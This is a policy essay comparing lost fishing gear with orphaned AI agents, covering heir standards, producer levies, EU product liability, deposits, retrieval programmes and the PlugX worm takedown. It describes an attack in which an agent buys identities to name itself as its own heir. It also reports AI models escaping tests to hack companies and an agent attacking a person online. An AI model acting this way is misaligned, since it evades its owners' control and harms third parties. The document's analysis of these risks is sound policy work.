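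An owner can name an heir and change that choice while alive. When a registry records the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If nobody claims it, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a publicly governed pool. They also vote on a new owner when an agent belonged to an online group that no longer functions. The scheme extends ERC-7878, a 2025 proposal for leaving blockchain tokens to an heir. Unlike tokens, an agent may keep trading while the heirs settle the estate.

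The standard depends on two facts that a blockchain can't observe, namely that the owner is dead and that the heir is human. Hu and Fangting's attacks are aimed at these:

- In a false death, attackers bribe or forge enough witnesses to have a living owner declared dead, and the protocol hands over the agents.
- In a suppressed death, someone keeps the record of a real death out of the registry and goes on collecting the agent's income.
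- An induced death is a murder committed because the agent will pass automatically to someone else.
- In self-inheritance, the agent buys identity credentials, hires people to pass the biometric checks and names a wallet of its own as the heir.

The fictional designers respond by requiring several independent witnesses who lose a deposit if they lie, a period in which the supposedly dead owner can object, and a delay before any transfer. Each remedy brings back an institution, such as a notary or a court, that blockchains were meant to make unnecessary. The length of the objection period is also hard to set, because a week may be too short for an owner in hospital, while three months gives an unsupervised agent a long time to trade.

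These attacks are less specific to AI than they look. Wills and life insurance also give people a reason to fake or cause a death, but courts can deal with this by investigating, reversing transfers and refusing to let killers inherit. ERC-42424 is dangerous mostly because it makes the transfer automatic and final. Self-inheritance is the most speculative of the four attacks, since it requires an agent that tries to keep itself running. But a human fraudster could create the same fictitious heir, so the identity check would need to be strong anyway.

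Much of the difficulty disappears if the rule requires proof that the owner is alive rather than proof that the owner has died. If the agent's permission to spend expires unless its owner renews it, an attacker gains nothing by hiding the owner's death and can't steal the agent by faking it. The heir would receive the records and could decide whether to restart the agent. An attacker could still steal the owner's key and renew in their name, or stop a rival's agent by preventing its owner from renewing, but these are more familiar security problems. Hu and Fangting are right that nobody can add an off switch to an agent that its deployer launched without one. Their standard wouldn't bind such an agent either because, as they acknowledge, compliance on an open blockchain is voluntary.

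Both approaches already exist for online accounts. Apple lets a user name a legacy contact, who needs an access key and a death certificate to get the user's data. Google's Inactive Account Manager notifies people the user has named once the account has gone unused for a period the user chose. The second approach suits agents better because it also works when the owner has just lost interest. As with any check that an owner is still active, the host would have to ignore the agent's own activity.

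An heir may also not want the agent, a problem Hu and Fangting leave open. A daughter who inherits a trading program she doesn't understand should be able to refuse it without becoming responsible for its losses. Company law offers a precedent for unwanted property. In England, whatever a dissolved company still owns passes to the Crown, which can disclaim it. An agent that everyone has refused should stop, and any money left in its accounts should go first to the people whose orders it had not finished.

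## Making producers pay

An heir can refuse an unwanted agent, and a bankrupt firm can't pay to clean up after one. A government can avoid depending on either by collecting the money earlier from the businesses that sell the product, an approach called extended producer responsibility. European countries have long applied it to packaging and electrical goods, and the EU now applies it to fishing gear too.

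### Who pays for an old net

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/904 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) gave member states until 31 December 2024 to set up producer responsibility schemes for fishing gear containing plastic. The producer is the business that first supplies the gear in a particular country, whether it makes, imports or sells it. This could be a Spanish net-maker selling in Spain, an Irish shop that imports crab pots from China, or an online seller that ships straight to a Danish skipper. A shop that buys from a domestic wholesaler isn't the producer, because the wholesaler supplied the gear first. Fishers aren't producers either. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that registers producers, says in its guidance *Q&A's EPR fishing gear* that foreign sellers must appoint a representative in the Netherlands, which gives the authorities someone to bill.

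Producers pay to collect, transport and treat old gear that someone has brought to a port or another collection point. They also pay for campaigns that tell fishers how to dispose of gear. They don't have to pay for finding or hauling up gear that is still in the sea. If a trawler happens to catch a lost net and lands it, producers pay for handling the net from the quay onwards, but not for the boat's time.

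The same directive is stricter with the makers of plastic cups, food wrappers and cigarette filters, who must also pay public authorities to clean up the litter. This may be because councils already sweep streets and beaches and know what it costs, while a search of the seabed could cost almost any amount. Without that duty, the gear schemes pay mainly for nets that their owners bring back. Like the port fee, free disposal may persuade some crews not to dump their nets, but it does not remove a gillnet already snagged on a wreck and catching fish.

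Producers will usually add the cost to their prices. Everyone who buys the same net then pays the same amount, whether they later return it, lose it or throw it overboard.

### What the schemes have collected

The European Commission's *Member States' reporting on single-use plastic (SUP) items and on fishing gear* (2026) gives the first EU-wide figures. For 2022, 23 member states reported sales of 22,900 tonnes of gear, and 20 reported collecting 7,500 tonnes, a collection rate of 32.7%. Most of the schemes did not exist yet, so this rate is a baseline for judging their later effect.

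The rate is also a rough baseline. The sales total includes at least three countries that are missing from the collection total, so the rate may be too low. Some countries reported rates above 100%, which can happen because the nets a port collects this year were sold in earlier years. Many countries surveyed only large producers and ports. The rate doesn't show what happened to the other two-thirds of the gear, which may be in use, in sheds, in ordinary rubbish or on the seabed.

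Figures from the schemes will arrive very late for the European Commission's evaluation of the directive. The Commission must finish it by 3 July 2027, when it may propose binding collection rates, and has already consulted the public, according to its *Single-use plastics*. But countries have 18 months to report each year's data, so the figures for 2025, the first full year in which every country should have had a scheme, are not due until the end of June 2027.

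Progress varies even among neighbours, as Re:Fish's *Cooperative framework and recommendations for collection and recycling of fishing gear* (2026) shows for three Baltic countries. Sweden has one producer organisation, Fiskekretsen, with 135 members and a nationwide collection system. It recycled 56 tonnes of gear from recreational fishing, or about 47 grams for each of the country's estimated 1.2 million recreational fishers. Finland had installed 75 permanent collection sites by March 2026 and planned 350 sites in all, including mobile ones. Estonia's ten or so gear sellers had not set up a producer organisation or public containers by January 2026, though they took used gear back directly from customers. Estonian law allows fines of up to €200,000 for failing to take gear back.

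National targets are modest. By 2027, Sweden wants to collect at least 20% of the weight of gear sold, according to Re:Fish's *Recommendations for Retailers and Producers on Plastic Fishing Gear* (2026). That is less than the EU average before the schemes began. Ireland set its non-binding "collection rate" for 2023 at 100 tonnes, according to a record from its parliament, the Oireachtas (2023). Without a sales figure, that target doesn't show what share of gear comes back.

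Providing bins doesn't guarantee that much gear will be collected. Re:Fish's Finnish partner put containers at nine stations and on a service ship in the Archipelago Sea, and collected 30 kg in 2024. The next year it collected 1,664 kg, but 840 kg came from one island with commercial fishing. One large delivery can therefore change a whole region's result.

### Iceland's collection and South Korea's deposit

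In Iceland, the fishing industry's vessel owners' association has run the collection of old gear for about two decades, under an agreement with the state's recycling fund. This arrangement takes the place of the recycling fee that the state charges on other products. Iceland reported to the European Commission that the gear sold there in 2022 contained 1,464 tonnes of plastic and that it collected 1,195 tonnes of plastic in old gear, or 82%. That is far above the EU's rate, though the Commission warns against comparing countries because they count differently. Iceland also has advantages that other countries can't copy. A few large companies own much of its fleet, and a company that lands fish at the same port every week can easily leave a worn-out trawl there.

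South Korea instead pays fishers to bring gear back. Since January 2024 the price of a new trap has included a deposit, which the fisher gets back by returning the old trap to a collection point. Asia Business Daily's *Buan County Introduces North Jeolla's First "Fishing Gear Deposit System"* lists deposits of 1,000 won for a spring trap, 2,000 for a round one and 3,000 (about $2) for a rectangular one. Buan County planned to add a reward of 700 to 1,300 won for each piece. In January 2026 the scheme expanded to gillnets, buoys and eel pots, according to Tridge's *Taean County is pushing forward the Fishing Gear Bond Collection and Management* (2025).

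These announcements don't include a return rate, so it isn't clear yet how well the Korean deposit works. The fisheries ministry estimated that the country's fishers abandon 38,000 tonnes of gear a year, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accumulating Marine Debris... Ministry of Oceans and Fisheries Introduces Immediate Removal*.

There is better evidence for deposits on drinks bottles. By 2022, 12 European countries had met the EU's 2025 target for collecting plastic bottles, and 10 of them had deposit schemes. The European Commission takes this as proof that deposits work. It is fairly good evidence, although the Netherlands had a deposit scheme and missed the target. Bottles are also an easier case than traps, because people empty a bottle within days and pass a shop every week, while a trap spends years at sea.

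### Why a deposit rewards return

Suppose a Korean fisher buys 100 rectangular traps, and returning each one at the end of its life costs 1,500 won in fuel and time (an invented figure). The table compares a flat fee of 3,000 won per trap with a refundable deposit of the same amount.

| | Flat fee | Deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Paid when buying the traps | 300,000 won | 300,000 won |
| Cost of bringing them back | 150,000 won | 150,000 won |
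| Refund | None | 300,000 won |
| Total cost if the fisher returns them | 450,000 won | 150,000 won |
| Total cost if the fisher dumps them | 300,000 won | 300,000 won |

With the flat fee, the fisher saves 150,000 won by dumping the traps, whereas the deposit makes returning them cheaper by the same amount. The fee could fund more collection points, which would make returning traps cheaper, but dumping would still cost no more than returning them.

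The deposit has to exceed the cost of the trip to return the gear. In this example, a spring trap with a deposit of 1,000 won would not be worth returning unless the extra reward of at least 700 won covered the shortfall. A shop in the Finnish town of Kaarina offered a 10% discount coupon for old gillnets and received one net.

A deposit can also bring in lost gear. If the scheme pays whoever returns a trap, a crew that hauls up someone else's has a reason to bring it ashore. But the scheme's operators need to be able to tell which traps carry a deposit, or people could claim refunds on old or imported ones. The European Commission lists supporting deposit schemes as one use of gear marks.

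### Who is the producer of an agent?

The gear directive charges the first seller because sellers are fewer and easier to find than fishers, some of whom will lose their nets. With an AI agent, several roles could count as that of the first seller. Microsoft filled two of them in the case of the pump manufacturer's forgotten ordering agent.

| Candidate | In the pump case | Reason to charge it | Difficulty |
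|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company whose model recommends the orders | It earns money from each request | It may not know what the agent does, and earns nothing from copies that others run |
| Agent builder | Microsoft, which makes the automation software | It decides whether agents expire by default | The builder may be a group of volunteers |
| Host | Microsoft, which runs the agent | It sees the agent running, bills for it and can stop it | An agent on a private computer has no host |
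| Deployer | The pump manufacturer | It chose the job and benefits from it | It may be dead, bankrupt or unknown |

The host is best placed to collect money in advance. It already bills the deployer, so it could add a charge at little cost, and it can reduce the charge by stopping abandoned agents sooner. The deployer should still be held responsible for the harm an agent does, just as a skipper who dumps a net breaks the law even if the net's seller has paid for a bin on the quay.

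A company that writes an agent and runs it on its own servers is builder, host and deployer at once, so there is no sale on which to charge a fee. The gear schemes have the same gap for fishers who make their own nets, but few fishers do, while many companies build their own agents.

### Product liability from 9 December 2026

A levy pays for expected costs. When a particular product hurts someone, the EU relies on product liability, under which the manufacturer must pay even if it wasn't careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The old rules still apply to anything supplied earlier, however long it stays in use.

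The new directive defines software as a product. Its preamble, which the legal database Lexaris reproduces, says that this includes software that customers use over the internet, and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The preamble also excludes "the mere source code of software" because it counts as information. None of the directive's articles mentions model weights. A developer could argue that a file of numbers is information too, but a court might well decide that a file that functions as a program is software.

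Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work
- loss or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work

Under the directive, the pump manufacturer could not claim for the $48,000 of unwanted seals, because it is a company and lost only money. Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer whom an agent attacked in a blog post, could not claim for damage to his reputation alone. The directive also wouldn't help companies hacked by AI models, as happened in the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) found no clear answer in the law.

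The rule on missing updates matters most for unmaintained products. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from a lack of safety updates that were within its control. The directive defines control to include the ability to supply updates, so a company can't keep the defence by choosing to stop supplying them. The position of open-weight developers is less certain, because they can publish a corrected model but can't install it on other people's computers. A developer that had published a fix would therefore have a much better defence than one that had published nothing.

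Suppose a company sells a household agent in 2027 and stops fixing it in 2029. In 2030 an attacker uses a flaw to delete a customer's family photographs. If the company still exists and could have fixed the flaw, it can't avoid liability by saying that the agent was safe in 2027. If the attack happens in 2038 instead, the customer is too late, because the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reaches the market. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but an abandoned product is unlikely to get one. For injuries that are slow to appear, the limit is 25 years.

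### The exemption for free software

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes an agent program as a hobby is safe from these claims. But a company that builds that program into a paid product is liable for the whole product, including the free part.

Software given away for free can still fall outside the exemption, because the directive treats free supply in the course of business as commercial. The privacy association IAPP notes in *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) that supplying software in return for personal data can also count as commercial. A laboratory that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services might therefore not qualify.

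The preamble, in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, describes free software as software with openly shared source code that users may freely use, change and pass on. Some open-weight models have licences that forbid certain uses, and many come without the code and data used to train them, so their developers can't be sure that a court would treat these models as free software.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product without the original manufacturer's involvement and then supplies it commercially takes on a manufacturer's liability. For example, if a company retrains an open model to give medical advice and sells the result, a patient could claim against that company.

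### When the liable firm has gone

The household agent's customer has a much weaker position if its maker has dissolved by 2030. The directive offers a few other people to claim against, but each covers a limited case:

- If the maker was outside the EU, the customer can claim against the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU.
- If a defective component caused the damage, its manufacturer is also liable. This could be the model's developer, if the fault lay in the model.
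- If the customer can't identify a responsible business in the EU, a shop that sold the product is liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month. Some online marketplaces have the same duty.

The last rule helps with anonymous sellers, but a shop can meet it by naming a bankrupt manufacturer. A foreign company that sells downloads directly to customers may have no importer.

The directive says that if all of these fail, member states "may" use or create compensation schemes for victims, preferably without public money. This includes cases where the liable firm is insolvent or has ceased to exist. But no country has to set up such a scheme, so a victim may receive nothing.

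### Deposits and insurance for agents

One way to collect removal costs in advance, as Stone and Stone propose, would be a refundable deposit on each agent.

If tracing and shutting down an orphaned agent takes five hours at $40 an hour, a host could take a $200 deposit when a deployer starts an agent and return it once the deployer has cancelled the agent's keys and settled its open orders. With 10,000 agents, of which 2% lose their owners each year, the host would keep 200 deposits a year, or $40,000, which would pay for shutting down the orphaned agents. A levy of $4 per agent per year would raise the same amount without tying up $2 million of customers' money, but it would give deployers no reason to close their agents properly.

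A deposit adds less incentive to stop an agent than to retrieve a trap, because stopping an agent already saves money, and someone who has forgotten an agent has probably forgotten the deposit too. Deposits would work better after a bankruptcy, because the administrator has to collect what the company is owed, and a list of its refundable deposits is also a list of its agents. A company's accountants might likewise ask about an outstanding $200 deposit every year. To keep the cost reasonable, hosts should require deposits only for agents that run for months and can spend money or write to strangers.

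Insurance suits harm to other people, because a single accident can cost far more than any deposit. In a 2017 resolution on robots, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance, a fund for damage that insurance didn't cover, and a register linking each robot to its fund. In 2020 Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. The Commission left this out of its 2022 proposal for an AI liability directive, which it withdrew in 2025. In the United States, the law professor Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers should carry more insurance the more dangerous their models are. Weil is concerned with disasters, which are a different problem from forgotten ordering agents.

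Ordinary insurance has a serious weakness for orphaned agents, because a policy lapses when the owner stops paying, leaving the agent uninsured just when nobody is watching it. The insurer could tell the host that the policy had ended, and the host could suspend the agent. Each yearly payment would then also show that somebody still wanted the agent, unless the payment was automatic.

Insurers would also need to know how often agents cause losses, and they have little experience to go on. If they guessed high, small firms could not afford cover, and compulsory insurance would amount to a ban.

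As a backup to motor insurance, EU countries must have a body that compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers, and insurers usually pay for it. A similar fund for agents would help people harmed by an agent whose deployer has vanished, and it would fit the compensation schemes that the Product Liability Directive allows. Careful deployers would pay for careless ones, but the fund could reduce this problem by charging hosts more for agents with keys that never expire.

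### Charging open-weight developers

None of this applies to a model that someone has downloaded and runs at home. It is tempting to charge the developer, because it is often the only company in the chain that a regulator can identify.

Sellers of fishing nets pay even though they don't lose the nets at sea. The case for making a model's developer pay too is that it chose a release it can't undo. It knew that people would go on using the model after support ended, and it could have tested the model longer or offered it only as a hosted service. Many developers also gain from free releases, through publicity, new staff and customers for their other products. If they pay nothing towards later harm, they have too little reason to consider it before release.

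A net seller earns money from every net and can add the charge to the price, but an open-weight developer earns nothing from most uses of its model and can't see them. It doesn't know how many copies exist, so it can't estimate a future bill, and it can't reduce the bill by stopping a careless user. A university laboratory could owe more for a popular model than it spent on training it. The safest response for developers would be to stop releasing open models, which would take them away from researchers, small firms and people who don't want to send private data to a large company.

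This argument has influenced legislation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have let the state sue the developers of the largest models over catastrophic harm. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected that it would hold original developers responsible for other people's misuse and so discourage open releases. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The case for making developers pay is stronger for disasters, which the bill covered, than for everyday harm, because a disaster could cost more than any user of the model could pay.

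For everyday harm, it makes more sense to charge the businesses that earn money from a model, such as a host that rents it out or a company that builds it into a product. They know how many customers they have, can pass on the cost and can switch to another model. The Product Liability Directive already takes a similar approach by making the seller of a finished product liable for its free components. Developers would still have to post an end-of-support notice and keep a security contact, which cost less. People who run a model privately would be outside the system, so a fund would collect nothing from them.

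### What a fund could pay for

Weight is a convenient basis for charging producers of fishing gear. Producers report how many tonnes they sell and ports weigh what they collect, so a scheme can calculate its fee per tonne by dividing one year's costs by that year's sales. If collecting and treating a tonne cost €500 (an invented figure), the EU's 7,500 tonnes for 2022 would cost €3.75 million, or about €164 for each of the 22,900 tonnes sold.

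Some costs of abandoned AI can be measured in a similar way.

| Cost | Unit | Evidence for a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing an owner and shutting an agent down | Hours of work | The host's closure report |
| Keeping a closed company's logs | Gigabytes stored per year | The storage bill |
| Taking over a failed identity issuer's records | Certificates | The issuer's register |
| Fixing a widely used model that its developer has dropped | Maintainers' salaries | Published fixes |
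| Repaying a person's direct losses | Money | Invoices and bank records |

Finding a unit for the income side is harder. A charge per agent would encourage companies to combine ten agents into one with ten times the permissions, which would be less safe. A charge on computing would fall mostly on busy, well-supervised agents. A percentage of the host's bill would be harder to manipulate but would also have little connection with risk, since the pump manufacturer's agent cost $150 a month and wasted $4,000 a week. A percentage with a surcharge for permanent keys is probably the most workable.

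Other costs have no usable unit. If an unmaintained model writes slightly insecure code for thousands of small companies, some will suffer break-ins that a maintained model would have prevented. Nobody could tell which companies these were, or how much of each loss to attribute to the model.

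## Retrieving what has been abandoned

A government can use money it collects in advance to pay crews to find lost gear and haul it up. A few programmes have run long enough to show the costs and benefits.

### Crab pots in Chesapeake Bay

In 2008, after years of falling catches, the US government declared the Chesapeake Bay blue crab fishery a commercial failure and released $30 million in relief. Virginia used a small part of the money to hire crabbers, who searched for lost pots with sonar in winter, when the crab season was closed. By 2014 they had removed 34,408 pots.

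Scheld, Bilkovic and Havens (2016), in *The Dilemma of Derelict Gear*, estimated that removing lost pots increased the crab catch by 13,504 tonnes, or 27%. They couldn't just compare catches before and after, because crab numbers were recovering at the same time, so they fitted a statistical model to the catches in 54 fishing areas from 1994 to 2014. In the model, an area's catch depends on the number of pots in use there, the number of crabs in the whole Bay, and the number of lost pots that crews removed from the area. The estimate is the difference between the model's results with the actual removals and with none. The extra crab was worth $21.3 million and the programme cost $4.2 million, or about $620 gained and $122 spent for each pot removed.

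This gain comes from reduced competition between lost and baited pots. Crabs gather around a lost pot even when it has no bait, and a crab exploring that pot isn't entering a baited one nearby. The gain doesn't include crabs saved from dying in lost pots, because both runs use the same crab numbers.

The estimate looks too high, though. Virginia's crabbers use about 300,000 pots and lose some 60,000 a year. If half the lost pots fall apart each year, as Scheld and colleagues assume, about 120,000 lie on the bottom at any time. The programme reduced that number by about 9%, or 11,000 pots. To account for the estimated extra catch, each lost pot would have to divert about 200 kg of crab a year, nearly six times the roughly 35 kg that a baited pot in use caught.

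Lost pots are most common in the busiest places, which may explain part of the gap. The gap may also arise because the programme sent crews where it expected to find the most lost pots, while the model uses a single crab count for the whole Bay. If crabs recovered faster in those areas for some other reason, the estimated gain would include some recovery that the clean-up did not cause. This risk is smaller because twelve of the areas had no removals and crabbers did not move their pots to the cleared areas. Even a fifth of the estimated gain would have covered the cost.

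Where crews look also matters. According to the model, removing a tenth as many pots, all from the ten most heavily fished sites, would have produced 60% of the benefit.

Removing lost crab pots doesn't pay everywhere. In Washington State's inland waters, removing a pot cost between $93 and $193 and saved crab worth $37 to $61. That calculation counts only the crabs the pot would have killed. It leaves out competition between lost and active pots, and this omission explains part of the contrast with Virginia.

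### The $831 million estimate

Scheld and colleagues extended their result to the main pot fisheries for nine species of crab and lobster. They estimated that removing less than 10% of the lost pots would add $831 million a year to landings. They assumed that each fishery's percentage gain is proportional to its loss rate. Virginia gained 27% with a loss rate of 20%, so under this assumption each fishery's catch should rise by 1.35 times its loss rate. Applying this rule to their figures for landings and losses reproduces the total, apart from rounding.

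| Species | Pots lost each year | Implied rise in catch | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|
| American lobster | 22.5% | 30% | $288 million |
| Blue swimmer crab | 70% | 95% | $188 million |
| Caribbean spiny lobster | 19% | 26% | $128 million |
| Snow crab | 20% (assumed) | 27% | $108 million |
| Blue crab | 30% | 41% | $62 million |
| Four others | 10% to 20% | 14% to 27% | $58 million |

The second row shows the problem, because removing fewer than one lost pot in ten would almost double the catch of blue swimmer crab, which Asian fleets land in large quantities. This species accounts for 56% of the extra tonnage because of a reported loss rate of 70%. If every fishery instead lost 8.6% of its pots a year, the average for traps in the 2019 review of loss rates, the total would fall to about $295 million.

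Other assumptions push the figure up. A 30% rise in lobster landings would probably lower the price, an effect that Scheld and colleagues say they lacked the data to include. Several of these fisheries, including Alaska's king crab and snow crab fisheries, have catch quotas, so more efficient pots would let their crews fill the quota sooner and burn less fuel, but not land more crab. The $831 million also leaves out the cost of removal, which would be much higher in deep, cold water than in a shallow bay. If the Virginia estimate is too high, every row is too high by the same proportion. The total is better read as an illustration of how much lost pots might matter than as a forecast.

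### Norway's yearly cruises

Norway has organised a retrieval cruise every year since 1983, according to the Norwegian Directorate of Fisheries' *Retrieval of lost fishing gear*. A hired vessel drags hooks along the seabed in places where fishers have reported losses. The cruises have brought up about 26,000 gillnets, with a combined length of more than 730 km.

In 2025 the crew recovered 1,687 nets, or 46.5 km, in 40 days, according to the Norwegian Directorate of Fisheries' *Handlingsplan for Ordningen for fiskeforsøk og utviklingstiltak* (2026). It was the third record in a row, although recent cruises have been slightly shorter. A record haul could mean that retrieval has improved or that fishers are losing more nets. Gjermund Langedal, who leads the cruises, suggests in World Fishing's *Norwegian clean-up operation sets new records* (2025) that fishers have come to trust the reporting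 system and so report more of what they lose.

Fishers have a good reason to report lost gear, because they may get it back. Owners got back 770 of the nets Norway retrieved in 2025, or 46%, compared with 8% of the units retrieved by Canada's programme. The Norwegian Directorate of Fisheries thinks that returning gear encourages fishers to report losses, but says it can't document this. The retrieval cruises depend on those reports. In 2005 the directorate put the recovery rate at up to 80% of reported nets when fishers supplied positions.

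Even so, the backlog is growing, because fishers report more lost gear than the vessel has time to collect. The Norwegian Directorate of Fisheries set aside 11 million kroner (about $1 million) for the 2026 cruise to try to reduce it. If the cruise retrieved as many nets as in 2025, each would cost about 6,500 kroner, or less if some of the money is counted towards the traps, rope and wire that also come up. FiskerForum's *Seabed cleanup underway* (2026) reported at the start of the cruise that crews had lost less gear in the Greenland halibut fishery, which would free time for gear that had always been a lower priority, possibly including snow crab pots. The directorate's *Marine litter* still describes prevention as by far the most cost-effective measure, even after four decades of retrieval.

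### Nets in Puget Sound

The nets in Puget Sound, Washington, are mostly left over from a salmon fishery that has since shrunk. According to NOAA, their removal began in 2002, after the state passed a law about it. Divers do most of the removal, once sonar or a camera has found a net.

The Northwest Straits Initiative (2008) reported that by 2008 its net-removal programme was recovering 3.5 nets per working day at about $4,000 a day, or roughly $1,140 a net. The following year the programme received $4.6 million in federal stimulus money to remove over 3,000 more nets (Northwest Straits Initiative, *Derelict Fishing Gear Removal Project*).

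Gilardi, Carlson-Bremer and colleagues (2010), in *Marine species mortality in derelict fishing nets in Puget Sound, WA*, compared the costs and benefits of removing nets. According to SeaDoc Society's *Recovering lost fishing gear and saving money*, removing a net costs $1,358 and saves $1,966 worth of Dungeness crab a year. At that rate, a removal pays for itself if the net would have kept killing crabs for about another eight months. SeaDoc adds that the savings continue for decades, but this is less certain because the net would have to stay open all that time, and many collapse much sooner.

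The nets also kill animals other than crabs. The Encyclopedia of Puget Sound reports that 5,809 removed nets held nearly 500,000 invertebrates, 5,716 fish, 1,116 birds and 81 mammals. These counts leave out animals that had decomposed before the divers arrived.

### Why some gear stays on the bottom

In 2008 the Northwest Straits Initiative's figures implied that about 3,900 nets remained in Puget Sound. Crews have removed at least 4,600 since mid-2009 and have not finished. The early estimate was low because surveys had covered only 11% of the known fishing grounds in the San Juan Islands and 18% of those in the north of the Sound. Without reports of lost nets, crews have to search the seabed to find out how many there are.

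Depth is harder to overcome, because divers can't work safely on deep nets and a vessel dragging hooks has little control over what it catches a kilometre below. Deep nets may also keep catching fish the longest. According to the Norwegian report from 2005, little grows on a net below 400 metres and the water is too calm to roll it up, so it can go on fishing for years.

Dragging can also do damage. In some narrow Norwegian fjords, power and fibre-optic cables lie loose on the bottom, and their charted positions may be wrong because fishing boats have snagged and moved them. Nets snag on the cables too. The directorate considers it too risky to drag heavy hooks there, so lost nets pile up. In 2026 it set aside 500,000 kroner to try a remotely operated underwater vehicle instead.

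Removing a lost trap may be illegal even when it sits in plain sight in shallow water. The trap still belongs to whoever lost it, and many places punish people who handle other people's traps, because stealing from an unattended trap is easy. Florida treats interference with traps as a felony. British law counts lost fishing gear as wreck, so a diver who brings up a net must report it to the Receiver of Wreck, and the owner has a year to claim it. These rules protect working fishers, but they also discourage the people most likely to find lost gear from removing it.

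One way around this is to retrieve gear during a closed season, when a pot still in the water probably has no one tending it. Another is for the authorities to retrieve the gear and return what they can, as Norway does. But even there, the ownership of unclaimed gear is unsettled, and the Norwegian Directorate of Fisheries' *Handlingsplan mot marin forsøpling 2021-2025* includes a review of the rights and laws that apply to it.

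### A worm that outlived its operators' interest

The question of whether someone may remove a thing that isn't theirs also came up with PlugX, a program that gives an intruder control of a Windows computer. In 2020 a hacking group known as Mustang Panda, which US prosecutors say worked for the Chinese government, made a version that spreads by itself through flash drives. An infected computer copies the worm to any flash drive plugged into it, and the worm infects another computer when someone opens the drive there and clicks on what looks like their folder. Each infected computer then contacts a fixed internet address and waits for instructions.

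By September 2023, one of these addresses had been abandoned. Two researchers at the French security company Sekoia took it over for $7, and infected computers immediately began to contact them. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports contact from 2.5 million internet addresses in more than 170 countries within six months, and from 90,000 to 100,000 addresses on a typical day. The daily figure is a better guide to the number of infected computers, because a home connection may change its address many times in six months.

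The worm was spreading with no one directing it, but it could still accept commands. It could not check who sent them, so anyone who paid $7 for the address could have used it to spy on the infected computers. Abandoned software can therefore be more dangerous than an abandoned net, because a stranger can take control of it and direct it at a new target.

Aimé and Meslay found two ways to remove PlugX. The worm already had a command to delete itself, which the researchers could send in a single reply, but this left the worm on any flash drive. They also wrote a small program that cleaned both the computer and any flash drive plugged into it, but this was much more intrusive because it moved and deleted files on the drive. Neither method could reach a computer that was offline or a drive that wasn't plugged in.

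Sekoia let governments decide whether to remove the worm because it did not want to alter thousands of strangers' computers on its own authority. The Hacker News (2024) reported that France began a clean-up on 18 July 2024. Abroad, 34 countries asked for records of which of their networks were infected, 22 showed interest in removing the worm and 10 did so, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. The operation sent the removal command or program to 5,539 addresses.

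The United States ran its own part under nine court warrants, the last of which expired on 3 January 2025. The Justice Department says the FBI first tested the self-deletion command to make sure it didn't affect anything else, then removed the worm from about 4,258 computers and networks. Even if none of these overlap with the 5,539 addresses, the two operations reached only about a tenth of the number that connected each day. The main limit was legal and political rather than technical, since the same short reply would have worked on every computer that connected.

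### Altering strangers' computers

The American warrants rely on a 2016 change to the federal rules of criminal procedure. Before that, a judge could normally approve searches only in their own district. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) explains that one judge can now authorise remote access to computers across the country, if the computers have been damaged by hacking and are in at least five districts. Investigators must make reasonable efforts to tell the owners, which they may do through internet providers. Courts can let them delay this notice.

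Edgar (2024), in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices*, supports such clean-ups but objects to using search warrants for them. The owners aren't suspects, and the government is repairing their computers, not gathering evidence against them. A single judge hears only the government's side and has no independent advice on what could go wrong. If the government may delete any code it describes as a tool of crime, it could also delete encryption or file-sharing software. Edgar wants Congress to pass a law that covers only hijacked devices, forbids copying other data, gives judges technical advice and requires a report on the results.

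Lawyers disagree about whether such an operation is a search under the Fourth Amendment. *Botnet Takedowns and the Fourth Amendment* (Zeitlin, 2015) concludes that the government could go further than it had by then without carrying out a search or seizure. *Government Hacking*, in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues that government hacking is always a search.

Asking owners to act is slower but raises fewer objections, and it can work well. In 2011 the FBI told internet providers which of their customers had computers infected with a program called Coreflood, and the providers passed on the warning with tools to remove it. The number of infected computers in the United States fell from almost 800,000 to under 100,000. Edgar reasonably takes the remaining infections as evidence that voluntary efforts have limits, but the warnings and tools still cleared about seven in eight.

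A clean-up may also leave the original weakness in place. In early 2024 the FBI deleted malware from hundreds of old home and office routers that Chinese hackers were using to hide their traffic. The hackers had got in because the manufacturers no longer issued security updates for those models, and the routers still lacked those updates after the malware was deleted.

These warrants would be a poor fit for an orphaned agent. PlugX was on each computer without permission, and hardly anyone would want to keep it. An agent that a dead man installed on his own computer is there lawfully, and his family may want its records. Unless an intruder has taken over the agent, hacking has not damaged the computer it runs on, so the 2016 rule would not apply. A court might still order the family or a host to stop the agent, which would be better than deleting it remotely.

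### What hosts can do

Most orphaned agents can be stopped without entering a stranger's computer, because they run on a host's machines or depend on accounts that a company controls. A host's contract usually lets it suspend an account for abuse or non-payment, and the host doesn't need a warrant to stop providing its own service.

| Who acts | What they can do | What stops | What may continue |
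|---|---|---|---|
| Server company | Suspend the server | Everything that runs on it | A copy of the agent on another server |
| Model provider | Cancel the key or account | The agent's decisions | Fixed steps that need no model, or the whole agent if it can switch to another provider |
| Bank or payment service | Freeze the card or account | Purchases paid for at once | Emails, posts and orders on credit |
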